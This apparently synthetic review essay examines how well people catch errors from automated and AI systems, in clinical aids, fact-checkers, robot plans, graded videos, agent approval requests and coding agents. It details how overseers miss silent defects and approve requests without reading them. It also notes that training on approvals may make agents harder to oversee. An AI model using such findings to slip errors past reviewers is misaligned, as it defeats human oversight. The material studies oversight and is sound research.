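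Whether a more advanced aid improves average accuracy depends on how often the automation fails. By the break-even calculation used for Skitka's simulation, an aid that raised routine accuracy by three percentage points and lowered accuracy during failures by 40 would improve the average as long as failures made up less than about 7% of cases. Most aids in real use fail less often than that, so more automation will nearly always improve average accuracy, even where the rare failures do the most harm.

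### Wrong advice in clinical decisions

The pooled estimate closest to a catch rate comes from medicine. In a doctoral thesis on clinicians' use of decision-support software, Goddard reviewed 74 studies, about 30 in healthcare and most of the others in aviation. Only four were similar enough to combine. Each compared clinicians who had incorrect computer output with a group who didn't.

| Task | Wrong decisions with the computer's output | Wrong decisions in the comparison group |
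|---|---|---|
| Heart traces with written cases | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Heart traces read by 30 physicians | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Heart traces read by residents | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Drug infusions checked by nurses | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Total | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

Clinicians given wrong output were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than clinicians without it (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). This is a relative increase. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 54% of these cases with the wrong output and 42% without it, a difference of about 12 percentage points. Those given the wrong output therefore had a catch rate of about 46%, and roughly four in five of their errors would probably have happened without it.

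The four studies agree well, and in each of them people did worse when the output was wrong. The study of nurses is less comparable with the others. The nurses looked for medication errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders, so the study compares two kinds of order rather than wrong advice with no advice. Leaving it out barely changes the estimate, which we calculate would be about 25%. The remaining three studies all concern reading heart traces, and there is no particular reason why the increase should be the same for mammograms or prescriptions.

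Goddard prefers a different measure, the "negative consultation", in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after using the software. Four studies found this in 6% to 11% of cases. Like the pathologists' 7%, these are percentages of all cases, including those in which the clinician had no right answer to lose. In one of the four studies, clinicians were right in 29% of cases before using the software and 50% afterwards, and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7%. They therefore lost about a quarter of their right answers (7 out of 29) and corrected about 39% of their wrong ones (28 out of 71). The net improvement was large because they started with many more wrong answers than right ones.

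### How an average can hide two changes

Newer reviews of AI in medicine mostly report accuracy, which combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each, but only 13 of them reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Wrong advice generally lowered accuracy, but clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice in two studies that compared agreement directly.

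Explanations are the clearest case of an influence that disappears in the average. Of 13 studies that tested whether explaining an AI system's advice improved performance, five found that it did, six found no effect and two found that it made performance worse. The separate results are more informative. In two studies, explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice. In three, they lowered performance when the AI was wrong, by persuading clinicians to accept its errors. One study belongs to both groups, so explanations there raised acceptance and lowered catches in the same experiment. (Explanations don't always persuade. In two other studies, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice.)

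Suppose explanations raise the acceptance rate from 80% to 85% and lower the catch rate from 50% to 30%. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer, the effect on accuracy depends only on how often the advice is wrong.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79.4% | 83.9% | +4.5 points |
| 20% | 74.0% | 74.0% | none |
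| 50% | 65.0% | 57.5% | −7.5 points |

Three teams could run this experiment with the same kind of clinicians and get the same two rates, yet one could report a benefit, another no effect and the third a harm. A reviewer who had only their accuracy figures would call the evidence mixed. This may well explain some of the disagreement among the 13 studies, though they also differed in their tasks and in the form of the explanations.

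The effect of experience also varied between studies. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more. Experts followed the AI less often than non-experts in five of ten studies, with no clear pattern in the other five. But in the two studies that looked specifically at wrong advice, experts were less likely to follow it, as in the mammogram experiment. If experts are also less likely to follow correct advice, the harm from that could offset the benefit of rejecting wrong advice in the average results.

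The same problem affects pooled results that look unambiguous. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 66% of cancers alone and 79% with AI, and correctly cleared 82% of cancer-free cases alone and 87% with AI, though it describes the overall difference in accuracy as not statistically significant. The 79% figure doesn't show how often clinicians accepted the AI's correct marks or how often they found cancers it missed. If the AI marked 90% of the cancers, clinicians would detect 79% by accepting 80% of its correct marks and finding 70% of the cancers it missed. They would also detect 79% by accepting 87% of its correct marks and finding only 7% of those it missed, but they would then be a much weaker safeguard against the AI's misses.

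#### Better than the clinician, or better than both

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and counted 121 (86%) as positive. They warn against treating this as an estimate of how well collaboration works, because "positive" could refer to accuracy, time saved or users liking the system.

Studies that measure accuracy usually compare clinicians using AI with clinicians working alone. A harder test is whether the clinician and the AI together do better than either does alone. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that passing this harder test is uncommon. Many studies lack the data for this test. Of 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone.

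The two rates explain why beating the AI is so hard. Each error a person catches improves on the AI's performance, and each correct output they reject worsens it. An aid that is wrong 10% of the time gives nine correct outputs for every incorrect one, so to beat the AI alone, a person's catch rate has to be more than nine times their false rejection rate. The reviewer in the earlier invented example caught 40% of errors and rejected 5% of correct outputs, a ratio of eight, and so made 895 appropriate decisions in 1,000. Accepting everything would have made 900. Review might still be worthwhile if a missed error does more harm than a needless rejection.

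### Faults that pooling can't remove

Pooling more studies reduces chance variation but doesn't correct an error that the studies share. Of the 34 comparisons that Rein and colleagues pooled, 27 involved aids that were wrong at least 12% of the time. The threshold, like the simulator experiments, is therefore of little use for judging aids that fail once in 1,000 outputs.

Inconsistent definitions are another problem. Researchers use "automation bias" for different measures, including the share of wrong advice that people follow, the increase in errors over an unaided group, and the measure behind the pathologists' 7%. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that used "automation bias" or "overreliance" to mean agreement with incorrect advice, while other studies measured agreement with all advice.

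Reviewers can also misreport what an experiment found, and readers can't detect the mistake from a pooled average. Goddard's review gives pilots in a 1997 report an omission rate of 55% and a commission rate of 0%. The 55% matches the experiment with the false engine fire, in which, according to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down the healthy engine. That account implies a commission rate close to 100% for that event, so if both accounts describe the same pilots, one of them has the result reversed.

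The rules for including studies also matter. Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 papers at the final stage because they had fewer than 30 participants. That minimum makes sense for comparing kinds of people, but it would exclude the mammogram experiment, which had 27 radiologists and 12 planted errors for each of them. A study with fewer people and more errors per person can give a better estimate of the catch rate than a large survey in which each participant sees one wrong answer.

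Selective publication is harder to assess. Reviewers usually test for it by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, but Goddard had too few studies to do this. Any bias could also run in either direction. The developers of a clinical AI system presumably have more reason to publish a benefit than a failure, which would make aids look too helpful and may have contributed to the 86% rate of positive results. Psychologists studying automation bias may find it easier to publish an experiment in which people follow absurd advice than one in which they sensibly reject it, which would make users look too credulous.

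Much of this would be easier to sort out if researchers reported, for every experiment, how many correct and how many incorrect outputs people accepted and rejected, along with unaided accuracy on the same cases. Reviewers could then calculate both rates under any definition and work out what they imply for aids that fail more or less often.

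## Experiments with people checking AI answers, grades and plans

General-purpose AI models can make mistakes when they answer factual questions, grade work or plan a robot's next steps. People checking them can't learn a short list of likely faults, as the AutoCAMS students could, and often have no gauge to check an answer against. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied people checking an unusually wide range of these tasks. They recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgements about 3,957 items.

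| What people had to decide | Items |
|---|---|
| Which statements about a culture are true | 1,227 |
| Which of two AI replies a user preferred | 800 |
| Whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task | 640 |
| Whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive | 464 |
| The answer to a reasoning puzzle | 300 |
| The answer to a factual question that takes a web search | 300 |
| Questions about bias and fairness | 120 |
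| Whether an AI system had behaved suspiciously while carrying out a task | 106 |

Every item had a reference answer. The researchers used only collections on which a test model was right less than 70% of the time, so AI errors were much more common than in most everyday use.

Some raters worked alone, and others had one of two kinds of AI help. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each but no indication of its confidence. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer was the group's answer.

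Groups working alone were right on 62.5% of items, groups with candidate answers on 61.7%, and groups with subtasks on 64.5%. On these figures, the help made little difference. But the results look very different when split by whether the model, answering alone, was right. (We worked out the percentages for items the models got right from other published figures.)

| Items | Group right, working alone | Group right, with that model's help | Change in points |
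|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | about 76% | about 84% | +7.3 |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | −16.1 |
| Gemini right | about 78% | about 89% | +11.5 |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% | −14.4 |

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Groups working alone answered about 500 of these correctly, while groups given Sonnet's candidate answers answered only about 280 correctly. Groups with this help gave about 220 fewer correct answers where Sonnet was wrong and about 190 more where it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. With Gemini's subtasks, groups lost about 210 correct answers and gained about 290.

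By the break-even calculation used for the flight simulation, the candidate answers would stop helping once the model was wrong on about 31% of items, and the subtasks would stop helping at about 44%. Sonnet was wrong on 35% and Gemini on 37%, so the candidate answers fell just short of breaking even and the subtasks passed. If the effects on reviewers stayed the same size, both kinds of help would clearly raise accuracy with a model that was wrong only 5% of the time. A company that measured only accuracy would then see an improvement even though its reviewers were correcting far fewer of the model's errors.

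As with the mammograms, the 20.6% and 21.8% are minimum catch rates. If we treat every wrong answer as agreement with the model, d′ is about 0.4 for groups working alone, about 0.2 with candidate answers and about 0.5 with subtasks. So the subtasks mostly made people readier to agree with the model. The candidate answers did too, but they also made people slightly worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

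The lost corrections matter because people working alone made different mistakes from the models. Human groups were less accurate overall than Gemini, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight collections. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet's answer and the unaided group's would have given the right answer on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But the researchers' automatic methods for choosing between the two did slightly worse on average than using the more accurate source for every item.

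### How far the comparison can be trusted

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational and don't claim that the help caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. But the people working alone did better where the model was wrong and worse where it was right, whereas a more able group should do better on all items. The model's influence can explain this pattern more easily than a difference in general ability can.

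The division into "right" and "wrong" is also imperfect, because it depends on the answer each model gave when tested alone, not on what raters saw. For the factual questions, the models could search the web when tested but not when helping raters, so some raters must have seen wrong suggestions on questions counted as ones the model got right. This may be why groups with candidate answers were 26.3 points less accurate on these questions than groups working alone. On the questions about bias and fairness, by contrast, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either kind of help.

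The researchers found and corrected a scoring mistake that had produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on the culture questions. People working alone typed their answers in various formats, and the scoring software discarded 25.8% of them. It discarded only 0.08% of answers from people with subtasks, whose screen kept them to one format.

### Why people missed the right answer

The list of candidates shown to raters often included the right answer. When Sonnet preferred a wrong candidate but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about users' preferences. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so guessing would have been right much more often. The raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet preferred, and the order was random, so the reasons given for the candidates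 presumably swayed them.

In one item, an AI trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips and then mentions the tips in its report to a manager. The reference answer is that the report is not deceptive, and all three people working alone agreed. Sonnet's reason for "deceptive" was that the agent was trying to obscure the true basis for the trade, while its reason for "not deceptive" referred only to "partial disclosure". All three people who saw these reasons chose "deceptive", but they were less confident than the people working alone. They seem to have had doubts but followed the model anyway, like the mostly nurse participants who accepted diagnoses they trusted less.

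Subtasks can steer people more gradually. Gemini divided a question about which of two replies a user had preferred into smaller questions, and filled in answers that favoured the wrong reply. All three raters chose that reply, after one to six minutes on the item. People working alone chose correctly in 27 to 80 seconds. On the culture questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtask answers, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. The method was meant to give people the parts where the model had low confidence, but they mostly reviewed answers it had already supplied. Across the study, spending much more time did not consistently make people more accurate.

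### Approving unsafe plans

The robot task is the closest of the eight to supervising a machine that acts. Raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. When shown detailed plans that were unsafe, groups working alone correctly rejected 89.7% of them, groups given candidate answers rejected 81.2%, and groups given subtasks rejected 84.9%.

Accuracy on safe plans rose with both kinds of help, so at least part of the change came from people approving plans more readily. Sonnet was more permissive than people. Among the detailed tasks, unaided groups refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe ones that the groups accepted. Sonnet also accepted 15 safe tasks that the groups refused. Advice from a permissive model could well make people more permissive, so that they approve more safe plans but also more dangerous ones.

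But only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, making an average of about 175 judgements each. A few unusually cautious people could account for much of the difference. The result justifies repeating the test with more people, but the exact figures may not be typical.

### Advice from a model that is unsure

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an overlapping team (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had already tried similar kinds of help on a narrower set of questions. They used GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception, and offered help only where the model was least confident. The model was right on 37.7% of the 122 such questions they analysed.

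Unaided groups answered 28.4% of these questions correctly. With the model's two most likely answers and a brief explanation of each, groups answered 38.3% correctly. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the 5.3-point rise could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence for the over-reliance that Xu and colleagues infer. We'd expect wrong advice to help less than right advice, and it didn't lower accuracy. The result fits equally well with people using good suggestions and getting nothing from bad ones.

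This result also differs from the later study's, in which groups with help lost more than 14 points on the items the model got wrong. One possible explanation is that the later study included errors the model made confidently, which probably came with more persuasive reasons. Another is that people rarely knew the answers to the earlier study's questions, so wrong advice could seldom turn a right answer into a wrong one. The two studies also used different models and mostly different questions, so neither explanation is certain.

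In the earlier study, participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order partly to avoid such effects, but their raters still seldom chose a correct alternative.

Groups using subtasks got none of the earlier study's deception questions right. The model divided up the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but left out the question of whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. This failure is harder to notice than a wrong answer because a person can do every subtask well and still never look for the problem, much like an operator whose display stays blank.

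### Evidence without a verdict

If a model's conclusions sway people, one remedy is to show them only the evidence the model found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on fact-checking. Raters judged whether single sentences from the AI model Gemini's replies to users were accurate. A separate fact-checking AI system split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

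The researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the fact-checker, and the others saw different parts of its output. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where its verdict was right 60.5% of the time. (It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences.)

| What raters saw | Raters right when the verdict was right | Raters right when the verdict was wrong | d′ |
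|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.9 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.2 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 1.0 |

We calculated the d′ column and estimated the 45% from the group's overall accuracy. Only the group in the last row saw the verdict, so only its figures are true acceptance and catch rates. The other two rows show how often people reached the same conclusion as the verdict, or the opposite one, without seeing it.

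The quotations made people better at telling true sentences from false ones. Adding the reasoning and verdict mainly made them more likely to agree with the fact-checker, so they accepted more of its correct verdicts but did much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, 73.3% of judgements were correct with quotations alone, 69.8% with everything except the confidence score, and 67.3% with no help.

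The quotations can be right even when the verdict is wrong. The fact-checker may have found the right web page and misread it, and a person who sees only the page can still reach the right answer. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which may explain why the quotations did no measurable harm.

Showing raters the fact-checker's confidence didn't protect them either. The confidence scores were fairly accurate on average, and for these sentences they were between about 50% and 62%, little better than chance. But raters who saw a verdict with its confidence score still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Raters who saw two opposing sets of arguments and verdicts avoided this harm, but they didn't benefit when the fact-checker was right. They had twice as much text to read as the group with the next most assistance, and many may have ignored it.

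Shi and colleagues cite this experiment and *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), which examined explanations and sources, to support showing people evidence rather than conclusions. The table supports the same advice for fact-checking, where a quotation can settle the question. Evidence is harder to supply for judgements about tone or fairness, since there may be nothing to quote.

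#### Money and practice

Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among people working without the fact-checker, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong. But it didn't reduce over-reliance. People who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than people with the same bonus and no help. Similarly, Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

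Practice changed the results more. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. On the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, the quotations no longer measurably helped raters, and seeing its full output, including the verdict and confidence score, now lowered raters' overall accuracy. Help that suits beginners may therefore become useless or harmful within months, even if the AI system stays the same.

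The study's most encouraging result came from using the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and the majority vote of people with quotations when it wasn't. This gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. Practice may also account for some of this two-point gain, because the people with quotations took part later and many had probably done the task before. The sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, so current models' mistakes may be harder to find with a web search.

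### Answering when one knows and deferring otherwise

A person can appear to supervise a model well without being able to judge its reasoning. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. They suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had contributed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggested that participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

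On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to be right. This doesn't prove that the longer conversations did harm, since people may have sent more messages when they didn't know the answer or the question was harder.

Suppose that a person knows the answer to 30% of the questions, and that the model does equally well on those and on the rest:

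accuracy together = 30% + (70% × model's accuracy)

| Model's accuracy | Accuracy together | Gain over the model | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 12 points | 30% |
| 75% | 82.5% | 7.5 points | 30% |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 points | 30% |

The person accepts every correct answer and catches errors only on subjects they already know. The gain over the model shrinks as the model improves because fewer errors are left to catch. In practice it would probably shrink faster, because a better model is likely to know most of what ordinary people know, so its remaining errors will mostly be on subjects they don't. If the person knows the answer to only 5% of the questions that the 95% accurate model gets wrong, the catch rate falls to 5% and the gain to a quarter of a percentage point.

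The strategy is sensible for someone who just wants the right answer, but it fails as supervision because the person contributes only knowledge, not an ability to find flaws in an unfamiliar answer. Research on scalable oversight aims to develop that ability, so that people can check AI systems more capable than themselves. An experiment in which people know many of the answers can therefore make a checking method look promising even if it would not work on harder questions.

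Recchia and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid this. They recruited 192 people and chose questions that are difficult without specialist knowledge, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave probabilities for two possible answers, discussed the question with the model and then gave new probabilities. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers.

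Reading both sets of arguments didn't help people overall, but it made them more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong. This seems to conflict with the results for Sonnet's candidate answers, which also came with reasons. The results may differ because GPT-4 had to argue for each answer, whereas Sonnet gave reasons for candidates it rated as more or less likely. In the insider-trading item, Sonnet's reason for the right answer was hardly an argument. Opposing arguments didn't help people overall in the Google DeepMind study either, so they probably help only under some conditions, such as when people read them and can ask questions afterwards.

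In a second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and checked them online. One group also had the model's guidance on how to research them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after doing the research, even when the answers were wrong. Like the AutoCAMS students who opened every necessary reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis, these participants looked for evidence. People who check an answer by looking for support will usually find some, and an organisation that records only whether staff did the research would not notice the problem.

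### Planted errors in grades

Grades are harder to check than factual answers, because careful people can disagree by a point. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested how well people notice wrong grades from an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience each watched 12 videos and rated them from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings.

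The researchers had changed some of the system's scores by at least two points. They excluded the planted errors that raters couldn't verify from the video or on which the experts had no clear consensus. This left 26 for the analysis, nine too generous and 17 too harsh. Participants knew the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

Participants caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, but with so few planted errors this difference could easily be chance. The two overall rates give a d′ of about 1.1. This agrees well with the researchers' own measure, which was a 77% chance that a participant agreed less with a randomly chosen wrong score than with a randomly chosen correct one.

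Dong and colleagues reasonably conclude that the experts used the system critically, but a reviewer who misses 56% of errors as large as two points on a five-point scale is a weak safeguard. Removing doubtful cases probably also made the remaining errors easier to find.

Participants did not always follow the errors they missed. They revised their own ratings for only 21% of the planted errors, so in at least 35% of cases they neither objected to the wrong score nor changed their rating because of it. They had already committed to a rating before seeing the system's score. Someone who spots a wrong score also has no reason to revise a rating that was already right, so a low revision rate isn't a sign of poor checking. In a job where people start from the system's score, an unnoticed error would go uncorrected.

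The system's correct scores seem to have helped. Where the researchers had planted no errors, the average gap between participants' ratings and the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the person who set the reference scores had read the system's comments first, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the system influenced both the participants and the reference scores.

People can also trust AI too little. In the aircraft-identification experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, cadets and members of the public discounted correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Like the teaching experts, they had given their own answers first. In the fact-checking study, even the most heavily assisted raters disagreed with about one in seven correct verdicts.

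### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, often ask the user for permission before they act. Their developers can easily record the approval rate. This is one minus the override rate, so it has the same weakness as the hospital records of dismissed alerts.

The weakness is more serious for agents because harmful requests are presumably rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 50 would do harm, and users refuse 250 of the harmless ones because they have changed their minds or want something done differently. The approval rate is 97.0% if users also refuse all 50 harmful requests and 97.5% if they refuse none of them. A slight change in the kind of work people give the agent could easily hide that difference of half a percentage point.

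A logged approval may not reflect a decision by the user. If a user tells the agent to stop asking about a certain type of command, the software might log each later command as approved, although nobody looked at it. The approval rate also leaves out harmful actions the agent takes without asking, so it doesn't change when the user misses one of these silent errors.

As with the hospital alerts, measuring the catch rate would require an audit that includes the requests users approved. The robot experiment needed no audit because the researchers already knew which plans were safe. But its raters only had to judge plans, and they often saw unsafe ones. A programmer who wants to finish a job and has approved several hundred harmless commands in a row may well catch a smaller share of unsafe ones than the 81% to 90% those raters caught.

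## What the measurements imply for human review of AI output

Review removes the errors that people catch, but it can add new ones when they reject correct output. Let w be the share of outputs that are wrong, k the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. If the reviewer fixes every error they catch, and every correct output they reject becomes an error, then:

error rate after review = w(1 − k) + (1 − w)f

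The first term covers the errors the reviewer misses and the second the errors the reviewer creates. Without review the error rate is w, so review helps only if:

wk > (1 − w)f

Review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's rejections are justified. In the 1,000-output example, errors rise from 100 to 105 because the reviewer misses 60 and creates 45 by rejecting correct outputs. If the aid improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer catches four of the ten errors but rejects about 50 of the 990 correct outputs, so errors rise from 10 to about 56.

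Solving the condition for w gives a break-even point of f ÷ (f + k), which is 11% for this reviewer. This is how often the aid has to be wrong before people improve on it, whereas the earlier break-even points were how often it could be wrong before people did better without it. We can do the same calculation for several of the experiments, because both rates are available for them.

| Task | False rejection rate | Catch rate | Break-even share of wrong output |
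|---|---|---|---|
| AI grades for teaching videos | 10% | 44% | 19% |
| AI fact-checker's verdicts, shown with its reasoning | 14% | about 45% | about 24% |
| Written medical cases, mostly nurses | 16% | 50% | 24% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 18% | at least 46% | at most 28% |

Few organisations would keep a tool that was wrong a fifth of the time, so these figures imply that review would usually do more harm than good. They probably overstate the harm, because people would presumably reject fewer outputs from a better tool, and rejecting a correct output doesn't always cause an error.

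### Second checks and second reviewers

A lawyer who doubts a genuine citation can look it up, find the case and leave the citation in. An organisation can likewise keep correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejects by sending every rejection to a second person. The table shows the number of errors per 1,000 outputs if this second person judges 90% of the rejected outputs correctly.

| Share of output that is wrong | No review | One reviewer | Rejections checked again | Rejections checked perfectly |
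|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 105 | about 69 | 60 |
| 1% | 10 | about 56 | about 11 | 6 |

With the worse aid, 85 extra checks turn a slight increase in errors into a reduction of nearly a third. With the better aid, a second checker who is right 90% of the time still leaves slightly more errors than no review, because about 50 of the 54 outputs the first reviewer rejects are correct. The checker would have to be right about 93% of the time to break even. Even a perfect second checker can't catch errors that the first reviewer accepted.

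To find errors that the first reviewer accepted, a second reviewer has to look at the accepted output too. If two people each miss 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 36% and catch 64%. They catch fewer if they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half of the errors are plain and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches 70% of the plain ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each still catches 40% overall, but together they miss 9% of the plain errors and 81% of the subtle ones, so they catch 55%, even if they never speak to each other. If both miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer catches no additional ones.

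Reviewers who see the same AI output are all influenced by it. In the insider-trading item, all three people who read the model's reasons chose the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would not have caught the error.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a second person review critical decisions. The EDPS says this review can be sequential, where the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it, or parallel, where both decide without knowing the other's view. Parallel review keeps the second person from deferring to the first, but both may still defer to the machine, so it would be safer to give one of them only the source material. The EDPS gives no figure for how often two reviewers miss the same errors. An organisation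 could find out by giving both the same planted errors and counting how many they both miss.

A second reviewer also adds false rejections. If either person can reject an output, and their false rejections are unrelated, the false rejection rate rises from 5% to nearly 10%. In 1,000 outputs from the aid that is wrong 10% of the time, a pair that catches 55% of errors would miss 45 and wrongly reject about 88 correct outputs. That total of 133 is worse than one reviewer's, unless someone settles the disputed cases.

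### Unequal harms and changing rates

The formula counts every error equally, although a missed error may do far more harm than a needless rejection. If it does h times as much, review helps when h × wk exceeds (1 − w)f. For the example reviewer, h has to be more than about 1.1 when the aid is wrong 10% of the time, and more than about 12 when it is wrong 1% of the time. An invented precedent in a court filing could well exceed the higher threshold, but a clumsy sentence would not. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time.

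A bigger difficulty is that k and f are not fixed. Someone who rarely finds an error has less reason to reject anything, so both rates will probably fall as the aid improves. The signal detection model shows how far they should fall. The example reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.39. If errors make up 1% of output and both kinds of mistake matter equally, this reviewer does best by rejecting almost nothing and catching only about one error in 200, so no change in how suspicious they are can make the review worthwhile.

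To halve an error rate of 1%, the reviewer would need a d′ of about 3.3, which means catching about 60% of errors while rejecting only one correct output in 1,000. In the experiments with AI answers and grades, d′ was between about 0.2 and 1.2. Telling reviewers to be careful won't close that gap. Sensitivity may also fall when errors are rare because, as the EDPS warns, attention tends to wander when there is little to find.

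### From warning lights to text and agents

The formula applies to any output that someone can score as right or wrong. The catch rates from cockpits and control rooms are harder to apply to other output, because a fire warning is a single claim that an operator can refute by checking a few gauges. A draft from a language model may contain 20 claims. If each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of drafts contain at least one error. A reviewer may correct one false claim in a draft and overlook another, so the rates only make sense for individual claims.

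Readers also have fewer reliable signs of error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy. Language models produce both whether or not the answer is right. To check an AI-written summary, the reader has to go back to the original document, if there is one.

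Omissions are even harder to catch. Williams reports that a New York judge identified "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings, which may, for example, ignore appellate decisions that bind the court. A pilot can scan a fixed set of instruments in case a display fails to report a problem, but a lawyer has no equivalent set to check. People probably catch a smaller share of omissions in such work than of unreported failures in the simulators, though nobody seems to have measured this.

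Suppose an agent carrying out a long series of actions asks for approval 50 times per job, and one request in 100 would do harm. The example reviewer would needlessly refuse two or three requests per job. A harmful request would come up once every two jobs on average, and the reviewer would stop it 40% of the time. That makes about 12 needless refusals for each useful one, which helps explain why users stop reading the requests.

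In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent. They gave six short programming tasks to each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it left a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it left a defect that the tests didn't detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

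They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39% (95% confidence interval about 29% to 51%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they had rated their confidence in the final code four or five out of five. The passed tests seem to have reassured them much as a blank display reassures a pilot. The 39% is a strict measure because noticing a defect but being unable to repair it counts as a failure.

In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence that the benefit of seeing a failure fades quickly. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, a wrong diagnosis still made students check more after 20 correct ones had followed. Beginners in the coding study fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and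 seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the way developers build agents makes oversight worse over time. Users must get their work done while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and messages faster than anyone can read them, and asks for approval so often that users stop paying attention. They then take shortcuts, such as experienced developers assuming that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

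Another part of the argument is that as people do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and awareness they would need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, a careless approval rewards the agent for output that is easy to approve, and the next version may be harder to oversee.

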